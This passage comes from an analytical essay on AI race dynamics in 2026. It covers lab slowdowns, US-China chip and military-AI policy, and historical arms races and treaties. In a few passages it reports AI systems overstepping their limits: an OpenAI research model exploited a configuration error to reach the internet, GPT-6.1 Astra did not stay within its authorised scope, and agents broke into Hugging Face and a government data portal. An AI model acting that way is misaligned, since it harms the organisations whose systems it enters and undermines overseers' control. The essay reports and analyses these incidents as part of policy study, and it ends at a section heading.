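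Some industry leaders did not join the call to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that there was still other pressure to move quickly. Some of it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. UA.News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the call, and it pointed out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

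OpenAI paused again in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a nearly finished product costs a company more than making a public statement, so this is fairly strong evidence that safety concerns can outweigh a company's wish to be first.

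The training pause was brief. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after using AI agents to attack its defences and fixing the flaws they found. Competitors had not waited for it to resume. According to 9to5Google, Google announced its new Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, though Google had presumably done most of the training before OpenAI paused.

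OpenAI waited until 23 October to disclose that it had resumed. For three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still holding back. Delays like this make pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI has begun to let outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, assess its safeguards. They found several new weaknesses but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings.

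On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for its next flagship system. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the work would not start until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) added that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei denied it was a response to any safety incident. He said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety than it had yet reached, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

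To back up the announcement, the company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks at one company is also a small step compared with even the more modest of Gan's common rules, which allowed a delay of up to 12 months.

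Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove that it had reliable protection against that level's dangers. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate the figure differently, so it is not yet a good way for rivals to check on one another.

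### How far rivalry explains the record

Companies' statements about their motives are useful evidence, but companies have reasons to slant them. A company that wants looser rules to save money can claim that competitors left it no choice. After an accident, a company has little to gain by admitting that it rushed. Anthropic could therefore have overstated the role of competition when it explained why it dropped its pledge, and OpenAI could have understated it in its account of the Hugging Face incident.

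The motives for slowing down are also open to question. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, asks whether the September announcements were a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown would help the labs financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. Investors could more easily see a path to profit if the companies stopped spending billions on an endless race.

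David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this. He argues that industries capture their regulators slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas the public debates AI openly and with suspicion, which weakens the power of business. A law that held back smaller rivals could still benefit Anthropic, but that alone would not make its safety concerns insincere.

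Competition can also reward caution. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the price rose 16 percent to $106.45. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the decision, because a broker recommended the shares that day and they also joined a major stock index. Still, there was no sign of investors punishing Anthropic for a delay that could let competitors get ahead. They may react differently if the delay lasts beyond January. In that case, the effects could appear in the second half of 2027, according to Yahoo Finance, as cited by UA.News.

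Rivalry put pressure on Anthropic without dictating what it did. In February the company dropped its promise to pause because competitors were racing ahead. In November it delayed its most important training run, although it still had strong competitors and no binding agreement with them. Comparing its behaviour at different times is a rough substitute for seeing how it would act without rivals, which nobody can observe.

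Much else had changed in those nine months. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its sale of shares, and the heads of rival labs had endorsed a slower pace. That endorsement fits the models in which a company is more willing to slow down when it expects its rivals to do so, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other changes. It would be more informative to see how labs respond to a rule that binds them all. If they then took precautions they had refused to take alone, that would be much stronger evidence that competition had been holding them back.

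The companies want common rules. OpenAI's researchers fear that, without an industry-wide agreement, careful firms will lose to reckless ones. But the authorities might treat competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants Congress to require independent testing and let a regulator block dangerous models. He also proposes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Altman and Brockman have not said what part the government should play, or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

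## What governments and armed forces say and do

The governments of the United States and China matter most for any common rules on AI. Many American officials describe the two countries as racing each other, but Chinese officials mostly reject the word. The danger depends largely on what each government hopes to achieve first, because a contest to sell AI or use it in factories gives a country less reason to take risks with safety than a contest to build superintelligence.

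### What the United States wants to win

In November 2024, the first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report was a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found little in the report to support this. A year later, President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research.

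The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", but it defined winning broadly. It expected the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It therefore planned to cut regulation, build data centres faster and export American AI to allies. It also planned research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most capable models for threats to national security. A country could win in this sense without being first to build superintelligence, and a serious accident would make its products harder to sell.

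By September 2026, Trump was calling all AI "super intelligence", or SI. When company leaders called for a slower pace that month, he answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He later said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he has also said the main thing that matters in the race is beating China. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times).

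Taken literally, the remark means that being first is worth almost anything, which is the first premise of the argument about racing. But Trump uses "SI" for AI in general, so he may only mean that the country with the best AI industry will come out ahead. He also told Fox News, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value".

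The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a federal safety policy for the leading AI companies. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

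Fear of losing to China could explain why the White House chose a voluntary accord, but a general dislike of regulation could also explain it, since the same administration has cut rules in industries where nobody claims to be racing. The accord at least treats the six signatories alike, so none of them falls behind the other five by hiring an auditor.

### Chips for a rival

The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell China, its main rival, some of the chips needed to build advanced AI, which suggests that it does not expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed that decision in the summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. Officials who favoured the sales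 argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That reasoning makes sense if the two countries are competing for market share, but the sales would be reckless if they were racing to build superintelligence.

The United States has since tightened its policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

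*黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), an analysis from the Hong Kong news site HK01, explains that under the rule, data centres outside China now need American permission to rent the computing power of US chips to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a special licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Washington suspects that companies in these countries pass restricted chips on to China or rent large amounts of computing power to it.

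The rule could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that American chips would still provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, including almost a third of the total from chips rented abroad. However, the rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia over suspected chip smuggling, so it is hard to tell whether it reflects a change of strategy or a response to embarrassment.

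Some of the people who want AI companies to slow down also want tighter export controls. According to HK01, Amodei has asked Congress to give itself the power to veto chip exports, require exporters to confirm where their chips are, and press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. His proposals would slow American labs and keep Chinese labs behind them, but Chinese leaders have an obvious reason to see only the attempt to keep China behind.

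### What China says it wants

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which its cabinet, the State Council, published in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through industry, research, public services and government. Its targets are for more than 70 percent of the economy and society to be using AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models that are months behind the best American ones.

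At Davos in January 2025, China's Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely accelerate without good brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits. It accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

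Such statements are easy to make, and they suit a country that is behind, since a government whose companies can't buy the best chips will naturally favour sharing. The practical constraints are better evidence than the speeches. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Other Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips, at least by American standards. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon said in the same month that it expected to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. Both companies have since said they will spend more.

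China's AI Plus plan sets no target for building AGI or superintelligence, but some Chinese companies have stated such aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its purpose.

### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the idea of a US–China race to superintelligence comes largely from American companies, officials and commentators, who have offered little evidence that the Chinese government is taking part. Like Arbel and Tokson, he fears that belief in such a race could bring it about.

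*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, makes a similar argument. It points out that American companies use the race to argue for data centres, energy and light regulation. OpenAI, for instance, has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win". The magazine has an interest in blaming Washington, but many American critics of the race make the same argument.

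China's behaviour in the chip market supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's products. A state in a hurry to reach superintelligence would want every advanced chip it could get. China is giving up computing power now to be self-sufficient later, which suggests that its leaders expect a long contest.

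There is also evidence against him. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, said that the country should attach importance to developing general AI. In 2025 Xi called for a national mobilisation of resources to make the country self-reliant in AI chips and software. None of this amounts to a Manhattan Project, but the Manhattan Project was secret, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove much. On the other hand, China would be unwise to run a secret state programme on computers in Malaysia that Washington can switch off, and it seems to have few spare chips at home.

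The strongest objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh may be that a race doesn't need two governments with the same goal. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, whether or not Beijing ordered them to, and the government could take over their work if that work began to look decisive. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. If he is right, American leaders have a competitor to worry about, even if Beijing's aims are only those stated in AI Plus.

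The contest over chips comes closest to a true arms race. American export controls pushed China towards making its own chips, and Chinese progress became an argument for tighter controls. But most of the money in American AI comes from companies competing with one another for customers, and it would probably keep flowing if China had no AI industry. The rivalry between the two countries is real, but the case that Beijing is already racing to build superintelligence remains weak.

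### How far apart the leading models are

Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it called the best model that anyone can download. The gap of about 12 points can't be converted precisely into months, and a Chinese model that isn't openly available to download could be closer.

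Public scores may understate the American lead over Chinese labs. American labs hold back some of their strongest systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has also accused Chinese labs of training on large numbers of Claude's answers. If they did, their scores would exaggerate how well they could do without American models to learn from. A lab can stay close behind by copying the leader's models, but it would need other methods to overtake the leader.

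A lead of several months matters for safety because it is about as long as the pauses companies have tried. OpenAI and Anthropic could pause for six weeks without losing their lead, but a pause of several years would lose it unless Chinese labs also slowed down or ran short of chips.

### Speed before safety in the armed forces

The US government has openly accepted more risk in its military use of AI for the sake of speed. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They were to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a new board could waive internal requirements not set by law.

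This is unusually direct evidence for the second premise, that speed reduces safety, because a government accepted less safety for more speed in writing and gave competition as the reason. But the strategy is about adopting AI that companies have already built. An unreliable targeting assistant could kill many people without bringing anyone closer to losing control of a superintelligence. A memo also can't show how much testing officers skipped because of it.

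Hegseth also wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule them out for ever. In late February, Hegseth gave him until the 27th to drop the restrictions. Amodei refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

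OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. The case is better evidence of how a government can push companies to loosen their rules than of companies undercutting one another. As in a race to the bottom, the department punished Anthropic, the supplier with stricter limits, and turned to a rival within hours. But OpenAI said that its contract ruled out the same two uses, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism. Anthropic also kept its limits despite severe measures against it, and it took the government to court. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

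Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

The Chinese army has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models and could carry out support missions by itself.

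Chinese officers have doubts as well. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found that defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. American concerns are similar. Liao expects commanders under pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines in advance which decisions people must make.

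International talks have not set such limits. A group of governments has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging progress, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration on military AI. China and the United States did not sign, although the United States had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024.

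### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have found it easier to talk to each other about AI than to join wider agreements. They held their first AI dialogue of this kind in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, insisting that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

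The channel is meant for events like the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing could mistake an accident for an attack. This is one of the few AI risks where both governments benefit from telling each other the truth quickly. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the danger of such a mistake in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as The Straits Times notes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

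The September announcement left open what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one informs the other. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, so a hotline between the governments would not have helped much in the first days.

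玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the channel to have agreed risk levels, reporting deadlines, and consequences for a side that fails to report. It also proposes giving more countries a say, which is close to what Kratsios rejected.

The two governments had promised another exchange by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

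The agreement is also much vaguer. Neither side put it in a written statement after the talks, VOA reported. China's news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved" in the decision, and a drone that picks its own target might be acceptable if nobody considers the strike "major".

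The Shenzhen agreement does not limit the speed of AI development, and it gives neither country's laboratories a reason to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that human control of weapons and the race for better AI were "very different" matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead in the race. This distinction shows that rivals can agree on a narrow danger while competing as hard as before.

The formal dialogue was to follow on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest but useful step towards common standards. It is unclear whether the session took place. HK01's review of relations between the two countries, from about 1 December, covers tariffs, chips and the Shenzhen summit but does not mention the dialogue.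 Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

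## What past arms races led to

Scholars have studied arms races for about a century, mainly to find out whether they lead to war. Their findings are relevant to the fear that rivalry between the United States and China over AI could end in fighting, but less so to the fear that people will lose control of the technology.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the best known of them. Two hostile states have arms levels x and y, which change over time t:

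- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is how fast a state's arsenal grows. The constants k and l measure how strongly each state adds arms in reaction to its rival's, while a and b measure how much the burden of its own arsenal slows it down, which Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

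The two arsenals settle at a stable balance if ab is greater than kl, so that fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is greater, any move away from balance feeds on itself. Suppose two identical states start with 10 units of arms each and a grievance of 2. In one case reaction is 0.2 and fatigue 0.3, and in the other the two numbers are swapped:

| Year | Arms of each state, reaction 0.2 and fatigue 0.3 | Arms of each state, reaction 0.3 and fatigue 0.2 |
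|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 61.5 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 202 |
| 30 | 19.5 | 583 |

The first pair levels off at 20 units each. The second never stops.

Because the condition multiplies the two reactions, a state that reacts strongly can't produce a runaway race with a rival that hardly responds. With fatigue at 0.3 on both sides, reactions of 0.6 and 0.1 still give a stable balance. But adding a third competitor can cause a runaway race even if every pair would be stable alone. If another identical state joins the stable pair in the table, each state reacts to two rivals at 0.2 each, and the total of 0.4 exceeds its fatigue of 0.3.

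Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They do not model the decision to go to war. He assumed that runaway growth in arms would end in war, although, as Smith points out, it could in principle end in bankruptcy.

The equations have also fit real data poorly. Richardson took the rapid growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support, but arms industries pressing their own governments for orders, or two states both arming against a third, could produce the same growth. Smith reports only limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real rivalries. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

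The same problem affects AI, since American and Chinese companies could both double their spending on data centres just to win customers.

### Counting wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined which of 99 serious disputes between major powers became wars. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each state's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. A high product was supposed to mean that both states had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

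Critics attacked both Wallace's score and his list of disputes. Multiplying growth rates can make one state's build-up look like a race, because growth of 4 and 25 percent gives the same product as growth of 10 and 10 percent. Much of the evidence also came from the two world wars, which Wallace counted many times by splitting them into pairs of states. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the Second World War had begun.

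Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce the result. He adjusted the coding and examined disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arming and war in every combination, and it survived when she removed the controversial pairs from the world wars. The counts for Diehl and Sample below each come from one version of their analyses:

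| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance, but the one Sample found almost certainly isn't. Even in her figures, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

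All three studies begin with a dispute, so they would miss any arms race that frightened two states into avoiding disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that arming deterred either.

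### Why the link may not be a cause

States that hate each other tend both to arm and to fight, so arms races and wars would be correlated even if arms races didn't cause wars. In a hypothetical group of 300 pairs of rivals, 100 are bitter rivals and 200 are milder ones. Half of the bitter pairs and a tenth of the milder pairs have an arms race. Whether or not they race, 30 percent of the bitter pairs and 5 percent of the milder pairs go to war. Then 16 of the 70 racing pairs fight (23 percent), compared with 24 of the other 230 (10 percent). These figures are similar to Sample's, even though arms races cause no wars in this example.

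Arms races can also precede wars without causing them. A government that expects a war will buy weapons for it, and the purchases will then appear to have caused the war.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly did this by comparing only states that were already rivals, and by modelling what leads to a dispute separately from what leads to war. But some rivals are more hostile than others in ways that no data set records. The evidence makes it hard to maintain that arms races generally keep the peace, but it doesn't establish how many wars they caused.

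Politicians have drawn whichever lesson from past arms races suited them. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how the peacemakers of 1919 blamed the First World War on armaments and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. After the 1930s, many people concluded that the democracies had armed too little against Hitler.

### When arming makes sense

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether arming was a state's best option given the threats it faced. If it was, he argues, the state was right to arm even at the risk of provoking a war, because holding back would have been worse. If the build-up was a poor match for the threat, it left the state less secure and made war more likely than necessary. In later work, he identified conditions that favour arming, including weapons that give the attacker an advantage and new technology that wipes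 out an existing lead.

A correlation between arms races and war does not by itself show that a state is wrong to race. But those who want to race have to show that the threat is real and that their build-up would reduce it. Both are hard to judge at the time, because governments know little about their rivals' plans.

In a 1958 essay that the Federation of American Scientists later excerpted, Samuel Huntington argued that races in the quality of weapons are safer than races in their quantity. He reasoned that a race in numbers demands an ever larger share of a nation's wealth, whereas each invention gives the side that is behind a new chance to catch up. Competition over AI models is largely a race in quality, which would be reassuring if no single breakthrough could decide it. Huntington's reasoning fails if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

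### Battleships, bombs and missiles

Germany began its naval race with Britain by passing laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-Online. He expected a fleet of that size to deter Britain and make it accept Germany as an equal world power.

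Britain instead built faster and settled its quarrels with France and Russia. By the outbreak of war it had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, to Germany's 26. Tirpitz would have needed 30 to reach his ratio. According to 1914-1918-Online, the race was decided almost as soon as it began. But German naval leaders wouldn't admit this, and talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912.

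The German fleet was a bad investment by Glaser's test, since it was very expensive and strengthened the coalition against Germany. Its role in causing the First World War is less clear. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* describes the race as one of many causes, but not the main one. The naval race grew out of hostility between the two countries and then shaped that hostility, which is why it is so hard to separate the effects of the two statistically.

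The Manhattan Project began from a fear that turned out to be exaggerated. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working towards one. The worry was sensible, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never built a working reactor. In November 1944 American investigators found papers showing how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

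The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The race may have been a rational response to the German threat in 1942, but it continued after that threat was gone. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan. The American monopoly lasted only four years, partly because spies inside the project passed designs to the Soviet Union.

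Bad information also contributed to the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some American forecasts put its arsenal at hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a huge force of its own.

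The two countries never went to war with each other, although Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea. Many people credit nuclear deterrence for this. Luck helped too:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding.
- In November 1979 data from a training exercise made American warning computers report a massive Soviet attack.
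- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one.

The bomber was in the air because the United States kept armed planes flying in case of a surprise attack. Rivalry therefore increased the danger of an accident, as the argument about AI races predicts. Four decades without nuclear war can't show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 40 years would still have been 67 percent.

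### How far AI resembles these races

The mistakes about German physicists and Soviet missiles seem the most likely to recur. In both cases, Americans overestimated their rival's progress and kept racing even after they had better information. The evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence is weak, but an American government could still act out of fear that it is.

Satellite photographs can show how many missile launchers a country has, but not what the programs in a data centre can do. A thief can also copy a finished AI model, which was never possible with a battleship. Rivals can, however, test each other's public systems, as the superpowers never could with missiles, so the worst misjudgements are likely to be about systems that a lab has not yet released.

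Governments ordered the battleships and missiles in past arms races, and they could stop ordering them. AI companies have their own reasons to compete, which a truce between governments would not remove. A country that limits AI may also lose medicines and economic growth as well as security, whereas Britain would have given up little besides security by building fewer dreadnoughts. But because AI has so many peaceful uses, a rival's investment in it is weaker evidence of hostile plans than a new battle fleet was.

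Economists have also questioned whether Richardson's approach suits technologies with increasing returns, where each advance makes the next one easier. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator's argument that such a race can settle at more than one level of arms, so an arms control agreement might move rivals from a high level to a low one. Such a race may also widen the leader's advantage and push weaker states towards other weapons. AI that speeds up AI research would be a technology of this kind.

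The historical record is least useful for judging the risk of losing control of AI. Wallace and his successors counted wars, and weapons such as battleships did not become harder to control as they became more powerful. The closest precedent comes from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues used well-tested physics to work out that it could not. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

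## Past restraint between rivals and ways to check limits on AI

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build missiles, but they signed treaties to limit them. Governments have given up whole classes of weapon, and scientists have paused promising research. Rivals can therefore show restraint. Whether restraint could work for AI depends on why it held in these cases and whether each side could see what the other was doing.

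### Missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, which they later cut to one.

Both countries had reasons to leave their own cities undefended. If one had built missile defenses, the other would have built more missiles to get through them, and both would have spent heavily without becoming safer. Both also doubted that the interceptors would work well.

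Each side could use satellites to check on the other, and both promised not to interfere with them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar, too large to build in secret, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government defended it for years, admitted the violation in 1989 and took it down.

The treaty limited launchers but not warheads, and one missile can carry several warheads. Both countries shifted their competition to fitting more warheads on each missile, and within a decade each had added thousands to its arsenal.

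Later treaties went further. Under a 1987 agreement, the two countries destroyed 2,692 shorter-range missiles while inspectors watched. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

All these treaties have since ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. It left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

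Better monitoring would not have saved them. American intelligence found the banned Russian missile, but the United States couldn't make Russia give it up.

### Germ weapons and the Baruch Plan

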